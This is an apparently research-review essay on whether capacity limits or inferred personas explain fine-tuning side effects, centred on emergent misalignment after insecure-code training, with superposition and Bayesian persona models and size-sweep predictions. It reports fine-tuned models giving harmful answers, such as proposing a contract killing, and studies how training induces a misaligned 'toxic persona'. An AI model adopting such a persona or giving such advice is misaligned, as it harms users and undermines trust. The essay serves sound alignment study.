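# Model-size comparisons as a test of capacity and persona explanations of fine-tuning side effects

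## Fine-tuning, its side effects and the two explanations

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers generally then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples, so that it writes better code or answers in a company's house style, for example. Fine-tuning often also changes behaviour outside the task that the examples cover, and these changes are called side effects.

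Researchers explain the side effects of fine-tuning in two main ways. The capacity explanation is that new training changes parts of the network that already store earlier learning, and so disrupts it. The persona explanation is that the model infers from the narrow training examples what kind of speaker it should be, then behaves as that speaker on every topic. Larger models should show smaller side effects if limited capacity is the cause, but they may apply what they learned more widely if the persona is the cause.

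### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the current interest in side effects goes back to an experiment that first appeared in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program, and the reply is insecure code with no comment or warning. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original GPT-4o rarely did.

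When Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful answers in about 20% of samples, compared with 0% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. It proposed a contract killing to a user who had had enough of their husband, and suggested expired medicines to a user who was bored. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

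The 20% figure comes from eight questions, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reprints. They ask, among other things, what the model would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party and how to make a quick buck. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team selected these eight after the fact because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was about 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of the answers to the eight questions counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model fine-tuned on secure code. Results also varied widely by question. The insecure-code model's alignment score was 32 points below the secure-code model's on the question that offers a wish,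 but only 2 points below on the one about a husband. The effect is real, but the 20% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general.

The experiment's controls make it useful for theory. Betley and colleagues trained one model, a matched benign control, in the same way on the same kind of requests, but with secure code as the answers. They trained another to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreak fine-tuning. They trained a third, the educational control, on the same insecure code as the main model, but with the user asking for it openly and giving a legitimate reason, such as a course on secure programming. None of these models showed comparable misalignment.

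The educational control is most relevant to the two explanations because the model learned to produce the same text and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the broad effect results from the apparent intent behind the answers, not just their content.

Two later findings qualify this picture. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, confirmed the near-zero result for the educational control, but then reworded the test questions to resemble its training prompts, with a remark about preparing materials for a class. On the reworded questions, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The request for teaching material had not removed the misalignment in GPT-4.1 but had confined it to contexts resembling the training prompts. Second, according to a reader's comment under the LessWrong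 post *model organisms for emergent misalignment*, the original rates on the questions fixed in advance were nearly equal for the insecure-code model (5.7%) and the jailbroken one (5.2%). The contrast with secure code is better supported. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the insecure-code model scored 83.4% for alignment on the 48 questions and the secure-code model 89.9%.

### An ordinary case of forgetting

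Most side effects are less dramatic than this. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of a meal from a description in English. The average error fell by about half. But one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, became much worse at recognising when a query had nothing to do with food. It recognised 99.6% of such queries before training and 10.7% afterwards. In the researchers' illustration, a nutrition-tuned model responds to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. When the meal description was not in English, the share of the three models' replies that were in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

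Catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting, is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. The same team found it in models that other developers had fine-tuned and published. Eight models specialised in mathematics rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on a competition test, but their score for following instructions about the form of an answer fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. The instruction-following score of eight coding models fell from 75.0% to 45.1%.

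None of this is harmful in the way that advice to hire a hitman is, but the two cases are less distinct than they seem. A model that reports carbohydrates in a greeting may have lost the ability to recognise a greeting, or it may have learned to answer everything as a nutrition question. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

### What fine-tuning changes in the model

A neural network turns its input into output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. The numbers set during training are called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size is described with two figures. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total, of which 22 billion are active for each token.

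Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each of which makes the example answers a little more probable. These steps lower the loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. This takes a lot of compute and memory for large models, so many experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*.

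LoRA leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small addition to them. Take one weight matrix W of the model, with d rows and k columns. In place of W the fine-tuned model uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. Only A and B learn. B starts out as all zeros, so that at the first step the model behaves exactly as before, and a constant factor α/r scales the addition. The saving is large. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries; at rank 32, A and B together have about 786,000, or half of one per cent. Rank 32 with α = 64 is also the setting that Schreiber and Goldstein took over from the original insecure-code work for their open models.

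Emergent misalignment appears with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in four model families, two from OpenAI with full fine-tuning and two from Qwen with rank-32 LoRA. Forgetting differs more visibly between the methods. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained to follow coding instructions scored 0.509 on tests of earlier skills with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After mathematics training, the scores were almost equal, at 0.567 with rank-256 LoRA and 0.559 with full fine-tuning.

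Whichever method they use, researchers run two kinds of test on the fine-tuned model. In-domain tests stay on the topic of the fine-tuning data, such as whether the model now writes insecure code or estimates carbohydrates well. Out-of-domain tests cover other topics, and side effects show up there. The difference between the two is one of degree. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for a reply in the form of a Python string, which brings an unrelated question closer to the training data. With other data, the two kinds of test can overlap. A model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will do badly on questions about human safety, partly because giving unsafe advice is the task it was taught.

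### How researchers measure the two side effects

Researchers commonly measure forgetting in two ways. The first is the rise in a model's loss on held-out text of the kind it originally trained on. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, computing the loss before and after fine-tuning. It is fine-grained and needs no judgement about which skills matter, but it doesn't show what the model has lost.

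The other measure is a fall in benchmark scores, as in the nutrition and mathematics cases. An average score can hide forgetting, since a model that forgets one fact and learns another scores the same as before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after. They also subtract the apparent forgetting that guessing would produce. On questions with two options, a model that guessed both times would go from right to wrong on 25% of them (a half times a half) without having forgotten anything. By this method, common training pipelines cause only low to moderate forgetting overall, much less than earlier work on sequential training suggested. Harmon and colleagues add that a newly wrong answer need not mean that the knowledge is gone, since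 the model may only have become worse at retrieving it.

Misalignment can't be graded against an answer key, so researchers use another language model as a judge. In the standard protocol, they sample many answers to each question, and GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* includes both judging prompts. Each score is an average of the numbers the judge might give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If an answer is a plain refusal or program code unrelated to the question, the judge returns a label instead of an alignment score. The researchers discard answers with coherence scores below 50 and count those with alignment scores below 30 as misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining scored answers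 that are misaligned.

The protocol's alignment prompt describes the researcher as worried about harm and not wanting to miss any, which may lower scores, though it would do so for the control models too. In Schreiber and Goldstein's variant of the method, two judge models scored the same 100 completions and agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coherence cut-off matters more for the question at hand. It sensibly keeps garbled text from being counted as malice, but it also discards the answers that would most clearly show general damage to the model.

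### The capacity account and the persona account

According to the capacity account, side effects come from interference between functions in a model with limited capacity. The same parameters serve many functions, so a change that improves one will disturb others. According to superposition, an influential theory, a layer even stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Bethune and colleagues hypothesize that smaller models forget more because they must divide their capacity between tasks, while larger models can learn a new task and keep most of what they learned before. The account extends to emergent misalignment if we treat good conduct as another piece of earlier learning, which training on insecure code damages. If the account is right, side effects should shrink as models grow.

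The persona account starts from the fact that a language model has learned to write as many different kinds of people. A persona is a consistent pattern of traits and values that the model expresses across topics, and an assistant uses much the same one for code, recipes and marital advice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest asking of each training example what sort of character would give this answer to this request. Someone who puts security holes in a stranger's program without saying so is probably careless or malicious, and training on such examples makes the assistant more like that person on every topic, but someone who gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is just being helpful. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found some evidence for this account inside the models. They compared internal activity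 before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controls the effect more strongly than any other. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model explains assistant behaviour.

The educational control favours the persona account but doesn't settle the matter. A defender of the capacity account can reply that the two training sets don't disturb the model equally. GPT-4o could presumably already write insecure code when a user asked for it. Such answers would then have been fairly probable from the start, so training would have had less to change and would have done less unintended damage. This reply is plausible enough to call for a further test, and comparing models of different sizes looks like a good one. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, built in much the same way. A researcher can apply the same fine-tuning to each and compare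 the results (a size sweep), without any tools to look inside the network.

The test is appealing because the two accounts seem to predict opposite effects of model size. Under the capacity account, more parameters mean more room and therefore less damage. Under the persona account, the damage could well spread further in a larger model, because it should be better at inferring what sort of person would write such answers and may have a more unified character for fine-tuning to change. Betley and colleagues do report more emergent misalignment in more capable models. But the capacity account was developed to explain forgetting, and the persona account to explain misalignment. Both could be right if forgetting falls with size while misalignment rises, since a large model may have ample room for new facts and still take on a worse character. A size sweep can test one account against the other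 only when both make predictions about the same measurement, such as the misalignment rate on out-of-domain questions.

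## Theory: why larger models should interfere with themselves less

The capacity account predicts smaller side effects in larger models because their internal representations have more dimensions. Two unrelated directions are more nearly at right angles in a higher-dimensional space, so training for one task interferes less with what the network stores for another. This argument works fairly well for forgetting but less well for emergent misalignment, because the network may represent insecure code and harmful advice in related ways.

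### How training on one task changes another

Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters, L_old for its loss on something it already does well, and L_new for its loss on the fine-tuning task. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training on the new task takes a small step against the gradient g_new:

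Δθ = −η g_new,

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. To first order (ignoring terms in η²), the old loss changes by the inner product of this step with its own gradient, g_old:

ΔL_old ≈ g_old · Δθ = −η (g_old · g_new) = −η |g_old| |g_new| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, cos φ is positive and the new training improves the old task as well. If they oppose each other, the old task suffers, and if they are at right angles, nothing happens to it. The same calculation applies to anything that has a gradient, including the log-probability of one particular harmful answer.

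Now suppose the two directions are unrelated and random in a space of d dimensions. If we scale both to length 1 and rotate the axes so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, and it is negative as often as positive. This gives about 0.031 at d = 1,024 and about 0.011 at d = 8,192. Increasing d eightfold cuts the size of a typical cosine by a factor of 2.8 and its square by a factor of 8.

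These values of d are typical widths of a layer, meaning the length of the list of numbers (the activations) that it passes on. The parameters are far more numerous, but width still governs the result. Take one weight matrix and one training example from each task. If the matrix receives the activations h and the loss calls for a correction δ to its output, the gradient is the product δhᵀ, and the inner product of two such gradients is

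(δ_old · δ_new)(h_old · h_new).

The new example interferes with the old one only if the two give the matrix similar inputs and also require related corrections to its output. When the inputs and corrections are both random, the cosine between the gradients is the product of two small cosines, or about 1/d.

When the model has learned an old skill well, it is near a minimum of the old loss, so g_old and the first-order term are close to zero. The next term is ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, where H is the Hessian of the old loss. At a minimum this term is never negative, so the new training can only damage the skill or leave it unchanged. For a step in a random direction, the average damage is ½|Δθ|² times the average curvature over all parameters. If the old loss curves sharply along a fixed number of directions, adding parameters lowers that average. Larger models should therefore still suffer less damage,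 provided that the steps are equally long.

Real gradients aren't random. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed a toy network in which each task reads the features it needs through its own readout vector. If the new task uses none of the old task's features, those features receive no gradient, however narrow the layer. The worst case is a new task that uses the same features but needs them to count in the opposite direction, and extra width doesn't remove that conflict. Extra width helps most in the intermediate case, when a feature is active during the new task but irrelevant to it. With p readouts in a layer of width d, such a feature can be orthogonal to all of them only within the remaining d − p dimensions, and in the toy network it loses capacity as p grows.

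Masip and colleagues also separate two ways a feature can become unusable. Its direction may move so close to others that no linear readout can recover it cleanly, or its direction may move but stay distinct while the later layers still read the old one. Realigning the readout repairs the second kind of loss. This fits Harmon and colleagues' observation that a newly wrong answer may reflect a failure of retrieval.

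### Superposition and interference

Much of the case for the capacity account comes from the idea that networks fit many features into limited space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions it can hold that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d for any fixed tolerance.

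In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

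The price is interference. Suppose a layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ says how strongly the feature is active. Projecting h onto the direction of feature j gives, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

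The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so a fully active neighbour looks like feature j at 31% strength even when j is absent. The two features further round have a cosine of −0.81 with j, but they cause no error when j is absent because the toy network's output function turns negative values into zero. The arrangement remains workable when features are sparse, because an absent feature adds nothing to the sum.

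Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from such small examples. But the crowding is clear at the output of a language model. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning can make this reading error lasting. If training pushes the activations along the direction of a target feature t, the readout of every other feature j shifts in proportion to vⱼ · vₜ. With random directions, each shift is about 1/√d of the intended one. When features far outnumber dimensions, any arrangement of directions has at least one pair that overlaps by about 1/√d or more.

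Overlap puts old learning at risk, but how much a model forgets also depends on how strongly it represents what it learned. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a sequence of synthetic tasks with known underlying features, replaying some old examples along the way. They tracked how strongly the network represented each feature and how much other features overlapped with it. The network forgot features most when they were weakly represented and heavily overlapped. It retained strongly represented features even when the overlap was high.

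### What happens if larger models store more features

The argument so far has assumed that a wider layer represents the same features. But a larger model knows more, and may use the extra dimensions to represent more features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a lower bound on interference. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared cosines between all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − d)/d, or n/d − 1 for the average feature. The pentagon meets the bound exactly, with 5/2 − 1 = 1.5. Total interference therefore depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, which falls only if the number of features grows more slowly than the width.

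Interference also grows with the number of features active at the same time. If k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error in reading one feature is √(k/d). The table shows both quantities for invented round numbers.

| Model | Width d | Features stored | Active at once | Summed squared overlap per feature | Typical reading error |
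|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,024 | 131,072 | 100 | 127 | 0.31 |
| Wider, same features | 8,192 | 131,072 | 100 | 15 | 0.11 |
| Wider, more stored and more active | 8,192 | 1,048,576 | 800 | 127 | 0.31 |
| Wider, more stored only | 8,192 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 127 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the wider model interferes with itself less on both measures. In the third, the number of features has grown in proportion to width, and the advantage is gone. The last row is a mixed case not covered by the usual argument. The wider model stores so many features that total overlap is unchanged, but that overlap is spread over eight times as many features, so each one has less. An old skill that uses a modest number of features would therefore be safer in this model.

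The output matrix is a real example of interference falling with model size, because it represents the tokens in a vocabulary that developers fix and that need not grow with the model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, at sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width, as the geometry predicts. In their toy networks, which also kept the number of features fixed, the loss fell at about the same rate across a wide range of feature frequencies. The part of the language models' loss that depends on size fell as 1/d^0.91, which is close to 1/d. Shi and colleagues note that these measurements cover only the output matrix and don't establish what happens in the rest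 of the network.

The number of features inside the network probably does grow with model size. The main tool for counting them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary of directions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, always allowing 32 active latents per token. For larger models, the autoencoder needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. Even a dictionary of 16 million latents left out a good deal of the information in GPT-4's activations. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with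 about 10% of its compute.

The result suggests that larger models store more features, but it doesn't count them. A larger model might also need a bigger dictionary because more of its features are active at once, while only 32 latents may be active. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, and the method can favour a dictionary much larger than the true number of features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial data set with exactly two features on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scores better than the best dictionary of two latents. They leave open whether the share of features in superposition shrinks as networks widen, and cite evidence on both sides. For instance, disabling a single neuron that tracks context raises the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

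The claim that larger models have spare room is less certain than it sounds. A narrower claim is that an unrelated change disturbs any one feature less in a wider layer. This holds even if the number of features grows, as long as the number active or altered at once grows more slowly than the width. Measuring that number across model sizes would help more than further counts of what models store.

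### Overlap between related features

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that emergent misalignment comes from overlap that is not accidental, unlike the overlap from crowding discussed so far. They argue that features for insecure code lie close to features for harmful behaviour, so strengthening the first also strengthens the second.

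The mechanism follows from the readout formula. If fine-tuning moves the activations from h to h + ηvₜ, where vₜ is the direction of a target feature such as insecure code, then the readout of a harmful feature j changes by

η (vⱼ · vₜ).

For directions of length 1, this is η times the cosine of the angle between them. A harmful feature with a cosine of 0.3 to the target gains 30% of what the target gains, and a feature at right angles to the target gains nothing. The harmful feature can gain even if the training data never mentions it.

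The team tested the idea on Google's Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. They fine-tuned each model with rank-32 LoRA for one pass through the data. The main data sets were secure and insecure code, which differed mostly in how the programs set file permissions. For example, a secure program might make a file readable only by its owner, while an insecure one might open it to every user. Others contained correct and incorrect advice on health, careers and the law. They then asked each model the usual eight questions and counted the misaligned answers under the standard protocol.

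They used published sparse autoencoders to find the relevant features. They showed the model pieces of code, asked it to classify each as insecure or secure, and picked the 100 latents whose activity correlated best with each label. They found toxic features similarly, using texts with very high and very low toxicity scores. For each pair of groups, they averaged the largest cosines between the latents' directions.

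Insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than secure-code features were, in every model family and at nearly every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, features for incorrect advice were also closer to the toxic features than those for correct advice, in all three fields. During fine-tuning, that model's activations on the eight questions moved quickly towards the insecure-code features, while their similarity to the secure-code features stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period.

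The researchers then used the geometry to filter a training mixture of secure and insecure code. They removed the half of the examples whose activations lay closest to the toxic features, and compared the results with those of two other filtering methods.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 53 |
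| Examples removed on a language model's judgement | 59 | not reported |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |

The geometric filter clearly beats random removal, cutting misaligned answers by 34.5% in the smaller model and 56% in the larger. Minegishi and colleagues say it also beats filtering by a language model, but the difference is only two answers. The experiment is also weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because a filter that removes the examples nearest to toxic features probably removes a lot of the insecure code, and that should reduce misalignment whatever causes it.

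The evidence is also mainly correlational, as the team acknowledges, because nobody moved the features apart to see whether the misalignment went away. The toxic features mostly raise the probability of swear words, which are a rough proxy for harmful advice such as hiring a hitman. Because the model had to classify each program, the "insecure" features may partly encode a general judgement that something is bad. Their closeness to the toxic features would then be unsurprising, though it might still affect behaviour.

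The table includes one comparison of model sizes. With the full mixture, the 9-billion-parameter model gave 29% fewer misaligned answers than the 2-billion-parameter model, which fits the capacity account. But Shi and colleagues point out that the description of the test doesn't give the total number of answers sampled. The counts therefore can't be converted into misalignment rates, and two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend in any case. Insecure-code and toxic features also stayed close across the model sizes, so there is no sign that this closeness disappears as models grow.

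There is also little theoretical reason to expect a wider layer to move related concepts apart. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that concepts end up close together because they often occur together in the pretraining text, and widening a layer does not change that text. Shi and colleagues review toy networks in which features that tend to occur together form clusters because the overlap helps the network reconstruct them. Extra room alone should not make such a network spread these features apart.

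Suppose that the features for insecure code and harmful advice have a cosine of 0.3 because of their meaning, plus a random part of about 1/√d from crowding, where d is the model's width. The part due to meaning is about 10 times the random part at a width of 1,024, and about 27 times at 8,192. As the model grows, fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features less but still spreads to related ones, so the side effect becomes more selective but not necessarily smaller. A larger model might learn finer distinctions and hold buggy code and malicious code further apart, or it might learn the connection between them better, and the geometry alone doesn't determine which.

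### Predictions for forgetting

The capacity account predicts that if researchers fine-tune several models from one family on the same narrow data, and the training moves each of them equally far, the larger ones should forget less. The prediction is most reliable for knowledge unrelated to the new task, such as history after training on nutrition, because the assumption of random directions is most reasonable there. Bethune and colleagues find less forgetting in larger models. Forgetting should decline more slowly with size if the number of active features grows with width, and it could stop declining if the two grow at the same rate.

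Extra width may do little to protect old skills that conflict with the new task. The nutrition model that answered a greeting with a carbohydrate value had learned to reply with a number to every message it saw in training. If that behaviour uses the same features as recognising an off-topic message, and training pushes them in the opposite direction, extra width won't help much. A size sweep that mixed conflicting skills with unrelated knowledge could therefore show hardly any trend, even if the capacity account were right about the unrelated knowledge.

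### Predictions for broad misalignment

Random crowding also predicts that broad misalignment shrinks with model size, but it doesn't easily explain why broad misalignment occurs at all. Cosines between random feature directions are negative as often as positive, so strengthening the insecure-code feature should weaken about as many harmful features as it strengthens. Random crowding can explain a consistent rise in harmful answers only if good conduct is also fragile, so that most disturbances make it worse. The damage should then be indiscriminate, with garbled and mistaken answers increasing along with harmful ones, and a matched benign control whose parameters changed as much in training should do about as badly as the insecure-code model.

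If the side effects come instead from overlap between related features, the harmful answers can be coherent and the benign control should be mostly unaffected. The misalignment rate may fall, hold steady or rise with model size, depending on how close the features are in each model and how strongly training pushes on them. A falling rate would therefore fit random crowding but wouldn't rule out overlap between related features. A steady or rising rate, after equally strong training, would be evidence against random crowding as the main cause, but it would not by itself favour a shared persona over harmful features that happen to lie near the insecure-code ones.

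## Theory: why a shared persona could spread training further in larger models

Under the persona account, broad misalignment should grow with model size if larger models are better at inferring character from the training answers. But a larger model may also be better at telling situations apart, and could then learn to behave badly in only one of them. The persona account therefore predicts a trend with size only with an added assumption about which ability matters more.

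### Learning to simulate speakers

A text is easier to predict if you know something about its writer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) points out that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next. A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring them from the first few lines of a document and using them to predict the rest.

According to the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, a language model learns to simulate a large cast of characters during pretraining, the first phase of its training. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users mostly deal with.

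Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible characters for the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each later training example, an input x paired with an output y, is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Characters likely to answer x with y become more probable, and the others become less so. The result is still a distribution, so the character can vary between conversations, and what a user writes can shift the distribution further.

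Narrow fine-tuning adds evidence of the same kind. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who uses those archaic names probably lived when there were 38.

Under the theory, learning about a character is also different from learning that the Assistant is that character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic requests and replies derived from the same content did. This makes sense if a villainous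 reply in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. A more mundane explanation is that web documents resemble pretraining text, so the model may already predict them fairly well and change less when it trains on them.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in all contexts. As *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, the theory doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning. It also doesn't predict a trend with model size, and Marks and colleagues leave its dependence on model scale for further work.

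### Fine-tuning as evidence about the speaker

Suppose that fine-tuning works exactly as the formal version describes, and that there are only two possible Assistants, a good one (G) and a bad one (B). After n training examples, Bayes' rule gives

P(B | data) / P(G | data) = P(B) / P(G) × ∏ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, B) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, G).

The left side is the posterior odds of the bad Assistant, and P(B) / P(G) is the prior odds. Each factor in the product is the likelihood ratio of one example, which is how many times more probable the answer is if the Assistant is bad. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

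log posterior odds = log prior odds + n·e,

where e is the average log likelihood ratio per example. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The table shows what happens with invented prior odds of 0.001 and 1,000 training examples.

| Evidence per example (nats) | Likelihood ratio per example | Total evidence (nats) | Posterior odds | Probability of the bad Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
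| 0.002 | 1.002 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 0.004 | 1.004 | 4 | 0.055 | 5% |
| 0.006 | 1.006 | 6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 0.008 | 1.008 | 8 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.010 | 1.010 | 10 | 22 | 96% |

In the last row, each answer is only 1% more probable from the bad Assistant than from the good one. A thousand such answers are nearly conclusive evidence that the Assistant is the bad one, even though a single answer is almost no evidence.

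The amount of evidence in an example depends on the model as well as the data, because e measures how much the model's predicted answers differ between the two characters. A small model may predict almost the same code from a malicious programmer as from a careful one, so e is close to zero. If larger models detect intent better, e grows with size. Suppose it rises in equal steps from 0.002 to 0.010 across a family of five models. The probability of the bad Assistant stays at 5% or less in the two smallest models, then climbs to 75% by the fourth. A size sweep would appear to show a threshold at which models become vulnerable, even though the underlying ability improved steadily.

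The amount of training data matters just as much. The odds become even when n·e reaches 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. This takes about 690 examples at 0.010 nats each, or about 3,450 at the smaller model's 0.002. With the 6,000 examples used in the insecure-code experiment, even 0.002 nats each would raise the probability of the bad Assistant to 99.4%. A size sweep with that much data might show no trend, even if larger models were better at detecting intent.

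The prior odds of the bad Assistant may also be lower in larger assistants, if developers train them more thoroughly. If those odds were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, 10 nats of evidence would raise the bad Assistant's probability to only 2.2%. A larger model could therefore misbehave less even if it were better at detecting intent.

The formula also explains the educational control. A good Assistant would write insecure code on request about as readily as a bad one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite training requests to ask for the bad behaviour so that the answers no longer suggest a bad character.

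This account oversimplifies training. Under Bayes' rule, a second pass through the same examples adds no evidence, but in practice it changes the model further. Thousands of similar programs from one data set also aren't independent pieces of evidence. A bad Assistant doesn't have to give a harmful answer to every question, so the last column of the table doesn't predict misalignment rates. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't support treating fine-tuning strictly as this kind of updating.

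Still, the persona account explains one finding more easily than the capacity account does. Wang et al. found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restores its alignment. This is easy to explain if the good character was still available and the examples only had to provide new evidence for it. It would be more surprising if the earlier training had destroyed much of what the model knew about good conduct.

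Weak evidence suggests that characters learned in pretraining matter more in larger models. Minder and colleagues inserted short moral reflections by a synthetic persona into the pretraining data, either from the start or only near the end. They then gave the finished assistants moral dilemmas, some of which included a risky, misaligned option. Starting early reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than starting late in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 19 points more in one with 3 billion. But the larger model had also trained on five times as much text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers also installed this character on purpose, whereas emergent misalignment is an unintended result of training on narrow data.

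### Why training finds the general solution

The two-character version leaves out an Assistant who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent. A model that learned to be this Assistant would also fit the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models usually learn to be bad in general instead.

They began by building new harmful data sets that cause broad misalignment more consistently, and with more coherent answers, than those in earlier work. Models fine-tuned on different data sets came to represent general misalignment along the same direction in activation space. The researchers also found a direction for the narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves on the training task alone. Models learned this solution when the researchers added a KL divergence term to the training loss. The KL divergence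 from a distribution q to a distribution p is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

summed over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. In fine-tuning, such a term usually penalises a model for departing from its original predictions.

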